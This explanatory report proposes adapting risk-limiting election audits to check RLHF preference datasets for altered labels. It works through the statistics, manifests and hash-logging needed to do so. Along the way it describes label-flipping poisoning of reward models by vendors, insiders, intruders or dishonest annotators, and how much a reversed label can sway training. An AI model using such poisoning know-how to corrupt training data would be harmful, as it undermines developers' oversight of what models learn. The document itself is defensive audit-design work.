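# Adapting risk-limiting election audits to verify human preference labels

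## What would an audit of preference labels have to show?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers collect many of these judgements, fit a second model to predict them, and use that model's scores to train the language model. The judgements are stored as rows in a data file, which may pass through several organisations and computer systems before training. Someone with access to the file could change rows without leaving obvious signs.

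Election officials face a similar problem, because machine counts can be wrong and full hand recounts are slow. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the machines' results until the evidence for the reported winner is strong or they have checked every ballot. The chance of confirming a wrong winner is at most a known value, the risk limit α. Applied to preference data, such an audit would support the fairly narrow claim that too few labels were altered to change what a model learns from them.

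### From one choice to a trained model

The basic unit is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources, and the person preferred that answer. The label records only this relative preference. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that a model can still learn from the label when both answers are wrong. Some interfaces collect finer judgements, on a scale of up to eight grades, but developers generally reduce these to a two-way choice before training.

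Write x for the prompt and y and z for the two answers. A reward model gives each answer a score, r(x,y) or r(x,z), and the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that a person prefers y, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

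To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, write the label as w = 1 if the person preferred y and w = −1 if the person preferred z. Fitting then means minimising

L(r) = −Σ log σ(w · (r(x,y) − r(x,z)))

over all comparisons. The penalty is small where the scores agree with the label and grows where they contradict it. In practice the reward model is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. If they train only that layer, Liu and colleagues note, the whole exercise is a logistic regression on the difference between two lists of numbers, one per answer. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model each list has 4,096 entries.

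Under this loss, a reversed label can affect the model more than a correct one. If the model already scores y above z by 2, a label favouring y pushes the gap up with a strength of 1 − σ(2), or 0.12, while a reversed label pushes it down with a strength of 0.88. At that gap, one reversed label offsets about seven correct labels on similar comparisons. Whether it changes any ranking depends on the rest of the data.

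In the classic two-stage method, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with weight τ keeps the language model close to a reference version of itself, because a model that drifts too far tends to produce answers that score well for bad reasons.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It starts from the same objective, which is optimised when the trained model's probability for an answer, π(y|x), is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ), where π_ref is the reference model. Solving for the score gives r(x,y) = τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when the scores of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted. Developers can therefore put the probability ratios into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the language model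 to the labels in one step. A DPO-trained model still implies a score gap between any two answers, so an audit still has a ranking that altered labels might have reversed.

### Four ways the data can be wrong

An altered label is the fault that most resembles a miscounted ballot. A person chose answer A and the system recorded A at the time, but the training file now has B. A data vendor, an insider at the developer, or an intruder in either company's systems could have changed it. A script that swaps two columns by mistake could also have caused it.

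A dishonest annotator acts earlier in the process, by deliberately picking the worse answer, which the system then records accurately. Kusaka and colleagues study an attacker who controls only the label, not the prompt or the answers, and call this "arguably the most realistic scenario". It is a problem for any audit whose trusted record (the evidence against which an auditor checks each item) is a log of what people clicked, because a dishonest annotator's label will match that log perfectly.

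Inserted comparisons are rows that no annotator judged, or rows in which someone has replaced the prompt or an answer. Kusaka and colleagues attribute them to a stronger adversary. Checking labels one at a time is a poor defence against them. The auditor first needs a manifest, which is a trustworthy record of how many comparisons exist and where to find each one.

Two people acting in good faith can also choose different answers. Liu and colleagues describe how annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and for a dataset like PRISM they regard the variation between people as a scientific signal. Such disagreement is common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 68–75% as a good rate for a reward model to predict labels unseen in training. Some of the remaining quarter to third is the model's own error, but a good part is likely to be honest disagreement. An auditor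 who asked a second person to redo a comparison and got the other answer would therefore learn very little about tampering.

| What is wrong | Who could cause it | What a protected log of choices would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Altered label | Vendor, insider, intruder, or a software fault | The file and the log differ |
| Dishonest annotator | An annotator, or a vendor that recruits or instructs dishonest ones | Nothing, because the file and the log agree |
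| Inserted comparison | Vendor, insider or intruder | A row with no matching entry, or with different text |
| Honest disagreement | Nobody | Nothing, and there is nothing to correct |

The vendor is in this table because of how developers buy the data. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor organises the annotators and delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, with a larger share of the early batches discarded for quality reasons. Rows can change at every delivery. Because of the discards, the final file is normally shorter than the vendor's records, so a missing row is not evidence of a problem unless somebody recorded what was removed and why. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) warned that this way of gathering preferences "opens the door to malicious tampering", and researchers have since steered models in experiments by flipping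 labels.

### How far training still relies on human labels

The limited public record suggests that developers still use human preferences. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and says that chats users rate thumbs-up or thumbs-down may also be used for training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) includes human-preference data in its description of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Google (2026) also includes such data in the Gemini training summary it published for the European Union.

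OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is less specific. It mentions synthetic data and data created by vendors and experienced professionals, but it doesn't mention preference labels, so it neither confirms nor rules out their use.

None of these documents gives a quantity, and there are good reasons to think the human share has shrunk. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, an AI judge can choose between two answers at perhaps a tenth of the price and agrees with people 85–90% of the time. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one without anyone having to choose. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains reward models for images and text on comparisons built without annotators, for instance by pairing a web caption with a deliberately damaged version of it. Lambert judges that the exact balance between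 human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He also notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outsiders cannot work out the balance from examples either.

The case for an audit doesn't depend entirely on that balance, because somebody can alter an AI judge's label between the log and the training file as easily as a person's. Frontier developers also aren't the only ones with such files. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how customers can tune Gemini on their own comparisons. Human labels are harder to audit because nobody can rerun the judgment that produced them.

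### The audit in outline

An auditor would start by defining the outcome, which for a reward model is the answer it ranks higher in each pair on a fixed test list. The auditor would then determine the margin, the smallest number of altered labels that could change that outcome. Next, the auditor would draw comparisons at random from the manifest, check each label against the trusted record, and keep a running measure of the evidence that the number of altered labels is below the margin. The audit could stop early only if this evidence passed a threshold, set so that if enough labels had been altered to change the outcome, the chance of ever passing it would be no more than the risk limit. If the evidence never passed the threshold, the auditor would check every comparison.

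The closest election rule comes from *Doing More With Less* (2025), a paper on audits that count mismatches. In these audits, officials compare a machine's record of a single ballot with the paper ballot and check only whether the two match. The reported outcome is correct if the share of matching records is greater than 100% minus the margin, with the margin expressed as a share of the records. For labels, this means the outcome is still correct if the share of altered labels is smaller than the margin. The file may still contain altered labels after a successful audit, and the audit would not identify them.

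Officials calculate an election margin by subtracting one candidate's total from another's. Preference labels can't be added up this way, because each label affects the scores of many answers at once, and the size of its effect depends on the other labels. A usable margin for a reward model therefore has to come from an analysis of the fitting procedure. If that analysis overestimates the margin, the risk limit is invalid.

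The running example is an invented dataset of 100,000 comparisons, each with one recorded label, audited at a risk limit of 5%. Its size is realistic, though at the low end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts a typical final dataset at 100,000 to 500,000 pairs. The comparisons are divided equally among 50 topics, with 2,000 in each. This is a simplification that makes it easy to see that 1,000 altered labels are only 1% of the dataset but would be half of a topic if they all fell in one.

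The 5% means that if decisive tampering had occurred, at most one audit in twenty would confirm the dataset. This differs from the probability that a confirmed dataset is bad, which also depends on how common tampering is, and nobody has a figure for that.

### What others have proposed

Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no published risk-limiting audit of preference labels, though one may exist under another name or inside a company. Several recent papers come close, using different approaches.

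The closest work in subject is *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026). In their system, a language model fills in ten attributes of a prompt and its answer, such as the topic and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight fixed rules turn the attributes into verdicts, and the answer with the better verdict wins the comparison. Since the system stores each step, anyone can recompute a label later without calling the language model again. Recomputing would reveal a label changed afterwards, provided that the stored steps had not been altered too. However, the system has no random sample or risk limit, and Lyu and Rahmani caution that a reproducible label may still rest on a misread prompt. A log of human choices would have the same weakness.

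The mathematics in *GateAudit* (Panda, 2026) suits an audit of preference labels, but the paper uses it to find the best of several AI agents on a fixed set of tasks without running every agent on every task, while capping the chance of naming the wrong winner. Panda can settle any doubtful case by running the task, but an auditor of human preferences has no equivalent test. On a software-repair benchmark where the leading agents were close, older audit methods of the type used in elections needed 84–99% of all the runs. An audit of a preference dataset with a tiny margin could likewise require checking nearly every label.

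Two other papers audit AI-made annotations. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines cheap AI labels with human checks to estimate an average, with error guarantees that hold whenever the researcher stops. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) chooses which AI decisions a person should review to keep the overall error rate below a target. Its simplest baseline, random review, has to cover 95% of decisions to guarantee a 5% error rate, because the purpose is to keep mistakes out of the final set. Testing a single claim about the whole file can take far fewer checks, since the auditor doesn't have to correct any labels.

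*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) already likens training on preferences to a multi-district election, with users' queries as the voters and the model's internal circuits as the candidates. It addresses how to combine conflicting preferences and takes the ballots as given.

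## How does a risk-limiting audit bound the chance of a wrong result?

In a risk-limiting audit, officials hand-count all the paper ballots unless their sample gives strong enough evidence for the reported winner to let them stop sooner. Most of the mathematics is for measuring that evidence so that the result stays valid however often officials check it.

### From spot checks to a risk limit

Hand checks of machine counts are older than this guarantee. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (Karov and Naor, 2023) traces them to 1969, when experts found that someone could secretly alter the punch-card counting system in Los Angeles to rig an election. A county committee then recommended recounting a random sample of ballots after every election. Many US states later passed laws requiring a hand count of a fixed percentage. California, for example, required a hand count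 of 1% of precincts, no matter how close the race was.

Statisticians improved on this by asking how many ballots officials would have to check to be fairly sure of finding at least one error if the reported winner was wrong. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009) explain in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* that this wasn't enough, because people and scanners sometimes read a hand-marked ballot differently, so almost any large sample contains a discrepancy. Officials had no rule for deciding whether one discrepancy justified counting everything. A risk-limiting audit is designed to make a full hand count very likely whenever the reported winner is wrong.

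Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, published the first such method in 2008. Three California counties tried it in four elections that year. By 2022, fifteen US states authorised or required these audits (Stark 2022, *ALPHA*).

Karov and Naor give a formal definition. Let b₁, …, b_N be the paper ballots, f the voting rule that turns ballots into a winner, and o the reported outcome. An audit is risk-limiting if, for every possible set of paper ballots,

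f(b₁, …, b_N) ≠ o implies P(the audit approves o) ≤ α.

The only randomness in this statement is the draw of the sample. The limit doesn't depend on how errors arose, so it is the same for a badly adjusted scanner and for an attacker who knows the audit method in detail. The definition also doesn't limit how much work the audit takes when the reported winner is correct. A procedure that always counted every ballot would satisfy it with α = 0. Research since 2008 has largely been about reducing the number of ballots an audit needs.

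### What the guarantee depends on

The trusted record in an election is a set of paper ballots that voters marked by hand and officials kept secure. Stark (2020), in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, warns that if the paper isn't trustworthy, an audit can show that counting errors did not change the result, but not that the result is right. This matters when a machine prints the ballot, because experiments have found that voters rarely check the printout, even when told to. Officials therefore need to establish that the paper is trustworthy before they start, in what Stark calls a compliance audit. A risk-limiting audit does not cover votes cast under pressure or by ineligible people, since the paper records them accurately.

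Officials must also finalize the reported results before they draw the sample. If someone could still edit the machine records after learning which ballots officials would inspect, they could correct the records for those ballots and leave the rest wrong. Nobody should be able to predict the draw either. Karov and Naor describe the usual solution, in which officials roll dice at a public meeting to produce the starting number for a random number generator. Anyone with that number can rerun the generator and confirm that officials pulled the right ballots.

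Stark compares the procedure to checking an expense report. The employee submits the claims and can't change them afterwards. The auditor checks whether the claims add up to the stated total, then compares a sample of them with the paper receipts.

Officials can stop sampling and switch to a full hand count at any time, and *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) notes that switching early cannot increase the risk. A full count of the trusted paper ballots gives the right winner by definition, and its result replaces the reported one if the two differ. The audit can't overturn a correct result because officials change the reported winner only after a full count.

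### Turning an outcome into averages

Suppose 100,000 people voted in a two-candidate election, and the machines reported 51,000 votes for Alice and 49,000 for Bob. Alice's margin is 2,000 votes, or 2% of the ballots. Correcting errors on just 1,000 ballots, or 1%, could produce a tie, because each ballot moved from Alice to Bob cuts the margin by two votes.

Stark's 2020 paper introduced SHANGRLA, a general way to set up the test, named after the initials of the paper's title. Officials give every paper ballot a score of 1 if it is for Alice, 0 if it is for Bob and 1/2 if it is invalid. Alice won exactly when the average score over all ballots is greater than 1/2. Stark calls the scoring function an assorter and the claim about its average an assertion. Officials test the null hypothesis that the average is 1/2 or less, and accept Alice's win only if the sample gives enough evidence to reject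 that hypothesis.

Other voting rules need other scores. If Alice needs two-thirds of the valid votes, a ballot for her scores 3/4 and a ballot for anyone else scores 0, which puts the average at exactly 1/2 when she has exactly two-thirds. More generally, suppose a result holds when a weighted sum of votes exceeds some number d, with a ballot b contributing the weight β_b. Karov and Naor set out a standard conversion, in which z is the smallest possible weight and N the number of ballots:

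score(b) = (β_b − z) / (2(d/N − z)).

The average score is above 1/2 exactly when the weighted sum is above d. This conversion works because each ballot contributes separately to the total. Preference labels don't, so the conversion doesn't apply to them directly.

Some outcomes need several assertions. If ten candidates compete for three seats, officials have to show that each of the three winners beat each of the seven losers, which makes 21 assertions. Each can be tested at a 5% error rate without the usual correction for the higher chance that at least one of many tests goes wrong, because the audit ends early only if all 21 tests pass. If the reported outcome is wrong, at least one assertion is false, and that assertion has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance that all 21 pass can't be higher. The same reasoning would apply to a reward model whose outcome consists of many test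 pairs, if the audit had to confirm all of them.

For some voting rules, the assertions are stricter than necessary. In instant-runoff voting, where voters rank the candidates, the known assertions guarantee that the reported winner won if they are all true, but the winner may have won even if some are false. Officials might then count every ballot to confirm a correct result, which takes time but doesn't increase the risk. Researchers are still extending the method to harder rules. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) covers a ranked voting system that fills several seats, and defines an election's noise level as the share of ballots whose paper and machine records differ. For a preference dataset, the corresponding quantity would be the share of altered labels.

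### A running measure of evidence

Stark's ALPHA method lets officials test whether an average is above 1/2 while they are still drawing ballots. It uses a single number, T, which starts at 1 and rises or falls with every ballot.

Let X_j be the score of the jth ballot drawn, which lies between 0 and some known maximum u. Let m_j be the average score of the ballots not yet drawn if the null hypothesis were only just true, so m₁ = 1/2. Before each draw, the auditor also chooses a number η_j between m_j and u, which acts as a guess at the true average. The update is

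T_j = T_{j−1} · (1/u) · [X_j · η_j/m_j + (u − X_j) · (u − η_j)/(u − m_j)].

In Alice's election u is 1, and the reported result suggests a guess of 0.51. Each ballot for Alice then multiplies T by 0.51/0.50, or 1.02, and each ballot for Bob multiplies it by 0.49/0.50, or 0.98. (These figures assume that officials return each ballot before drawing the next, so that m_j stays at 1/2.)

If the election was really a tie, the two kinds of ballot are equally common and the average multiplier is (1.02 + 0.98)/2 = 1. T may rise or fall with the next ballot, but its expected value equals its current value. If Bob really won with 51%, the average multiplier is 0.49 × 1.02 + 0.51 × 0.98 = 0.9996, so the expected value of T falls slightly with each draw.

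When the null hypothesis is only just true, the expected value of X_j is m_j. Replacing X_j with m_j gives the bracket an expected value of η_j + (u − η_j) = u, which the factor 1/u cancels, so T is expected to stay the same. If the true average is lower, the bracket's expected value is smaller, because a higher score raises T when η_j is above m_j. A sequence whose expected next value equals its current value is a martingale, and one whose expected next value is never higher than its current value is a supermartingale. The auditor may change the guess from one draw to the next, but must choose it before seeing the ballot. Otherwise the expected value of T could rise even though Alice had lost.

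The risk limit comes from a 1939 result, Ville's inequality, which says that if T starts at 1, is never negative and has an expected value that never rises, then

P(T ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

At a 5% risk limit, the threshold is 20. To see why the inequality holds, suppose Alice lost and the auditor stops when T reaches 20 or the ballots run out, whichever comes first. No step raises the expected value of T, so at the end it is still at most 1. It is also at least 20p, where p is the chance of reaching 20. So p is at most 1/20, or 5%.

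This covers every point at which T might reach the threshold, so officials can check T after each ballot and decide whether to continue. If they instead repeated an ordinary 5% test after every ballot and stopped at the first favourable result, their chance of confirming a wrong winner would rise well above 5%. Even specialists can easily make this mistake. Karov and Naor describe an earlier sequential audit whose true risk could exceed its stated limit as the sample grew.

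T can also be understood as the fortune of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets on each draw that Alice's support is above the tie point. If Alice didn't win, the bets are at best fair, and a gambler making fair bets has at most a one in twenty chance of ever turning one unit into twenty. Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas had already developed tests of this kind in *RiLACS* (2021), and Stark shows that ALPHA belongs to the same family.

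Officials usually set each ballot aside after drawing it, which changes the null average slightly. Suppose they have checked 10,000 of the 100,000 ballots and found 5,100 for Alice. If the election were a tie, the other 90,000 would contain 44,900 votes for her, so m_j is now 44,900/90,000, or about 0.499. The formula stays valid with this new value.

The choice of η_j affects only how fast the evidence accumulates. BRAVO, an older, simpler method, fixes η_j at the winner's reported share, so it can need enormous samples if the reported winner did win but with a different share. ALPHA can update η_j using the ballots already drawn, which reduced the sample by five orders of magnitude in some of Stark's examples.

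### The same election audited in two ways

The calculation so far describes a polling audit, in which officials look at random paper ballots and ignore how the machines read them. The number of ballots they need follows from the two multipliers. If the reported result is right, the logarithm of T grows on average by

0.51 · ln 1.02 + 0.49 · ln 0.98 ≈ 0.0002

per ballot. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, and 3.0/0.0002 gives an average of about 15,000 ballots. With a margin of μ the growth per ballot is close to μ²/2, so the sample size is roughly 2 ln(1/α)/μ². Halving the margin would therefore quadruple the work.

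A comparison audit, which checks the machine's records against the matching paper ballots, requires a machine that keeps a separate record of every ballot and some way of locating each one, but the sample is much smaller. If Alice didn't really win, at least 1,000 of the 100,000 records must be wrong. The chance that n random draws would miss all of them is then at most 0.99ⁿ, and setting this equal to the risk limit gives

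n = ln α / ln(1 − 0.01) = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.

So if officials draw 298 different ballots and every one matches its record, they can stop. If they return each ballot before the next draw, they need 299 draws. The number hardly depends on the size of the election. With ten million ballots and the same 2% margin, officials would still need about 300.

A polling audit needs many more ballots than a comparison audit because each ballot it draws provides less evidence about the outcome. In a polling audit, 49% of the ballots count against Alice even if the machines made no mistakes, and a lead of 2% is hard to distinguish from a tie amid that much variation. A comparison audit starts from a complete set of records that add up to a win for Alice, so the auditor only has to check how many of them are wrong. If the machines worked properly, nearly every ballot drawn matches its record. Fuller,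 Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, give the general scaling as log(1/α)/μ² for polling and log(1/α)/μ for comparison. With a margin μ of 2%, polling needs about fifty times as many ballots. An audit of labels would be a comparison audit, since the training file already lists the labels to be checked.

SHANGRLA also turns a comparison audit into a question about an average. In Alice's election, a record that matches its ballot scores 1/1.98, or about 0.505, and a record that wrongly shows a vote for Alice scores 0. An error that took a vote from Alice would score about 1.01, because correcting it would increase her lead. With exactly 1,000 errors in Alice's favor and none against her, the average is 1/2. Officials can then use the same ALPHA test as before.

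The figure of 298 applies only if the sample contains no errors. The simplest way to see the effect of a single error is to score a match as 1 and any mismatch as 0, then test whether the average is above 0.99. The results below come from putting those values into the ALPHA formula, with a 5% risk limit and officials returning each ballot before drawing the next.

| Auditor's guess at the share of matching records (η) | A match multiplies T by | A mismatch multiplies T by | Ballots needed if all match | Ballots needed with one mismatch |
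|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0101 | 0 | 299 | Every ballot |
| 99.9% | 1.0091 | 0.1 | 332 | 587 |
| 99.5% | 1.0051 | 0.5 | 595 | 734 |

The top row repeats the error-free formula. Assuming perfect records gives the smallest possible sample, but a single mismatch then reduces T to zero permanently, which forces a full hand count. Allowing for one error in a thousand adds 33 ballots to an audit that finds no mismatches, and means that one mismatch no longer forces a full count. All three choices respect the risk limit. They differ only in how much work the auditor risks, and the auditor has to choose before seeing any results.

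Real plans need larger samples than the textbook figures. For a 2% margin and a 5% risk limit, Fuller and colleagues calculate 395 ballots for a comparison audit and about 22,000 for a polling audit. Their comparison figure allows for a small rate of machine errors, and both samples give officials a 90% chance of finishing in one round. The 15,000 above is an average, and many audits would need more.

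In many places, voting machines report only totals for whole batches, so officials can't run comparison audits of single ballots and have to count entire batches by hand. Stark (2023) notes that Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards this way, and calculates that his newer method, ONEAudit, would have needed about 1,300. Labels in a data file are easier to check individually, because an auditor can open any row without reading the ones around it.

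### When the list of ballots is wrong

These calculations assume that officials can draw fairly from the complete set of ballots, which requires a manifest listing how many ballots each batch contains. Fuller and colleagues give an example of an inaccurate manifest defeating an audit. One batch holds 49 ballots, all for Alice, and another holds 51, all for Bob, so Bob won, but the manifest swaps the two sizes. Officials running a polling audit choose a batch in proportion to its listed size and then a ballot from within it. They therefore draw a vote for Alice 51% of the time, and drawing more ballots strengthens the evidence for the wrong candidate.

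A comparison audit fails in another way. If someone deletes four of Bob's 51 ballots from both the machine records and the manifest, Alice appears to lead 49 to 47. Every remaining record matches its paper ballot, so officials find no errors. Hall and colleagues mention a real case in Humboldt County, California, where a voting system's database dropped 197 ballots without warning.

Officials could instead draw the paper ballots first and look up the matching records. That would expose the deletion but miss invented records, which have no matching ballots. Similarly, an auditor of a preference dataset can't find deleted comparisons by sampling rows from the training file, or inserted ones by sampling from the original log.

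An audit can keep its risk limit despite gaps in the ballot records if officials know the largest number of ballots that could exist. Under the rule in Stark's SHANGRLA paper, they add a placeholder for each missing ballot and count any placeholder they draw as a vote against the reported winner. Many gaps will make the sample larger or force a full count.

Making a manifest can take far longer than the audit itself. To avoid relying on the machines' own totals, officials normally count the ballots in every batch by hand, even though they don't read the votes. For California's 16 million ballots, Fuller and colleagues estimate that this would take nearly 14,000 hours. They propose a cheaper check:

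1. Officials weigh or measure each batch to get a rough estimate of its size, accurate to about 5%.
2. They compare these estimates with the sizes that the machines reported, and go no further if any batch is clearly inconsistent.
3. They draw some batches at random, with larger batches more likely to come up, and count the ballots in those batches exactly.
4. If every counted batch is close enough to its reported size, they accept the machines' list and begin the audit.

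The third step uses the same reasoning as the error-free formula. If badly listed batches contain a share p of the ballots, the chance that k draws miss all of them is (1 − p)ᵏ. Officials set aside part of the 5% risk limit to cover that chance. They also run the audit as if the margin were a little smaller, to allow for size errors too small for the check to catch. Both adjustments increase the number of ballots they must compare.

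With a 3% margin in California, officials would count about 21,000 ballots for the manifest instead of 16 million. The comparison sample would grow from 263 to 836 ballots, and the whole audit would take about 32 hours, roughly 438 times faster than with a full manifest. A polling audit would be 27 times faster. Direct ballot selection, a new method from the same paper in which officials draw the paper ballot first and also check for duplicate identifiers, would be 10 times faster. For Connecticut at a 1% margin, the comparison sample would grow from 1,020 to 3,496 ballots, and the audit would take about 121 hours.

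These times come from a model rather than a trial. They rest on assumptions such as 35 seconds to pull one ballot and about three seconds per ballot to count ballots for the manifest. The check is also strict, since a single batch outside the tolerance makes the audit inconclusive. But the time saving is so large that moderate errors in the assumptions wouldn't change the conclusion.

The same paper also finds that a comparison audit needs only a reliable upper limit on the total number of ballots, not the exact size of every batch, which may matter more for a preference dataset. With such a limit, the California sample stays at 263 and officials have no further manifest work to do. A developer that knew the maximum number of comparisons its annotators could have produced would be in a similar position, though it would still have to account for any rows it had deliberately removed.

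### Audits of things other than votes

Karov and Naor argue that these audits suit any calculation over many inputs collected by an error-prone process, and they work out the case of a census in detail. Some countries use a census to divide parliamentary seats among regions, so counting errors can move a seat from one region to another. Many countries also revisit a small random sample of households a few months or years later to estimate the census's accuracy. Karov and Naor treat the census as the reported result and the second survey as the trusted record. Because the survey's size is already fixed, their audit reports the risk limit that the available sample supports, rather than sampling more households until it reaches a chosen limit.

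Karov and Naor simulated this for Cyprus, which divides 56 seats among five districts. When the census and the survey agreed on every household, surveying 0.87% of households was enough for a 5% risk limit. When the two could differ on 5% of households, the survey had to cover 1%, which is about the usual size. Cyprus publishes only district totals, so Karov and Naor generated the household data themselves. They therefore present the simulation as a test of the method, not as something officials could use immediately.

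The same method failed for the US House of Representatives. With 435 seats and 50 states, one seat nearly always depends on a very small number of residents, so a much smaller error could change the allocation than in the other country. Even a survey of 10% of households, about ten times the size of the real one, lowered the risk limit only to 75%.

The census audit also differs from an election audit in that officials ask the household again and accept the second answer as correct, instead of going back to an original document. That is reasonable for the number of people who lived at an address on a given date, because the question has a factual answer that most households can remember. It is much less reasonable for asking which of two responses a person prefers.

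## What could take the place of the paper ballot when people disagree?

An auditor of preference labels could compare each sampled row with a protected log made when the annotator chose, with a second judgement by the same annotator, or with a fresh judgement by a trusted person or an AI judge. Only the log works like paper ballots, because it preserves the original choice. If a row doesn't match the log, something changed after the annotator chose. The other methods collect a new judgement, and people often choose differently the next time, so a mismatch can occur even if nobody has touched the file.

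| Trusted record | What a match supports | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Protected log | Nobody changed the label after the system logged it | Whether the annotator was honest, or whether the system logged the real choice |
| Second judgement by the same annotator | The annotator still prefers that answer | Whether a mismatch comes from tampering or a change of mind |
| Fresh judgement by a trusted annotator or AI judge | Someone else prefers that answer too | Whether a mismatch comes from tampering, dishonesty or honest disagreement |

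### Protecting a log of choices

An ordinary database of choices would be weak evidence, because someone who can edit the training file may also be able to edit the database. A hash commitment makes such edits detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same number, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a number. The annotation system would hash each choice as the annotator makes it and send the hash to an outside organisation. Anyone with the original entry could later hash it again and check that the result matches the hash the organisation received.

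For one comparison, the system would compute

c = H(s, i, x, y, z, o, w, t),

where H is the hash function, i an identifier, x the prompt, y and z the two answers, o their order on the screen, w the label and t the topic. The remaining item, s, is a long random number that the system keeps with the entry. Without it, anyone who had the prompt and the answers could hash the entry once with each possible label and see which version matched. The system also has to mark where each item ends. Otherwise someone could move words from the end of the prompt to the start of an answer and leave the hash unchanged.

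The log should record the order of the answers as well as the label. If it held only "A", someone could swap the texts of A and B in the training file and reverse the preference without changing the label. The log should also record the topic if auditors sample each topic separately, since someone could otherwise move altered rows into a topic that gets less scrutiny.

The log should also record each choice in its original form, before developers reduce graded judgements to two-way labels. The developer has to commit to the conversion rule too, because changing it could alter many labels at once. Lambert notes that in longer conversations, the preferred answer usually becomes part of the next prompt. Each entry from such a conversation therefore needs the whole conversation up to that point.

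A scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public preference dataset, shows why logging has to start before any processing. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), correcting the bug changed which answer was rated higher in nearly half of all examples. People found it only by manual inspection, months after the release. A log of the faulty scores would have matched the released file, so comparing the two would not have revealed the bug.

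Sending 100,000 separate hashes to an outsider is unwieldy, so the system can combine them. It hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one number remains, the root of a Merkle tree. For 100,000 entries this takes 17 rounds. The outside organisation needs only the root and the number of entries. To check one entry, the auditor recomputes the root from the entry, its random number and 17 intermediate hashes. Choices made since the last handover have no protection, so a developer should hand over a new root every hour or day instead of waiting for the vendor's weekly delivery.

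Labels have an advantage over secret ballots because the vendor can identify the paid annotators who made them, whereas nobody can ask a voter to vouch for a particular ballot. Each annotator could sign every choice with a digital key stored on their own device. A vendor or intruder who later changed a choice could not produce a valid signature for the new version.

The developer also has to freeze the training file before the auditor draws a sample, as officials do with election results, and can do this by publishing the file's hash.

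The audit also needs a check for duplicate identifiers. Fuller and colleagues describe how duplicates can hide false records when officials draw paper ballots and look up the matching entries. If several ballots share an identifier, they all lead to the same entry. Other entries can then have identifiers that appear on no ballot, so drawing ballots never leads officials to them. This is easy to prevent in a data file, because a program can search all the identifiers for duplicates before the audit.

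If the developer has a complete and readable log, a program could compare all 100,000 rows with it, so sampling would be unnecessary. Sampling becomes useful when each check takes work outside the developer's own systems, such as fetching a signed copy from an annotator's device or getting permission to decrypt a private conversation.

### Checking the log before relying on it

Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, say that without trustworthy paper a risk-limiting audit is "security theater" and could even replace a correct result with a wrong one. They list the main steps of the compliance audit that officials should carry out first. The right-hand column below adapts those steps to preference labels.

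| What election officials check | A counterpart for a log of labels |
|---|---|
| The ballots sent out equal those cast, spoiled and unused, and no polling place has more ballots than voters who signed in | The comparisons shown to annotators equal those labelled, skipped and discarded, and no annotator has more labels than the payment records support |
| Each voter was eligible and received the right ballot | Each label came from an enrolled annotator who had the right instructions |
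| Numbered seals are intact, and two people accompanied the ballots whenever they were not locked away or under surveillance | The roots match, and two organisations hold copies of them |
| Equipment logs and voters' complaints contain no unexplained problems | Software logs and annotators' complaints contain no unexplained problems |

The payment records are especially useful because a different department, or a different company, usually keeps them, so the annotation system isn't checking itself.

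A harder problem is that a log of clicks is an electronic record made by software, and Appel and Stark reject such records as evidence of how people voted. If the annotation page shows that the annotator picked A but transmits B, the hash and signature will protect B. Appel and Stark describe the same weakness in internet voting, where a compromised phone or computer can encrypt and send a different vote from the one on the screen.

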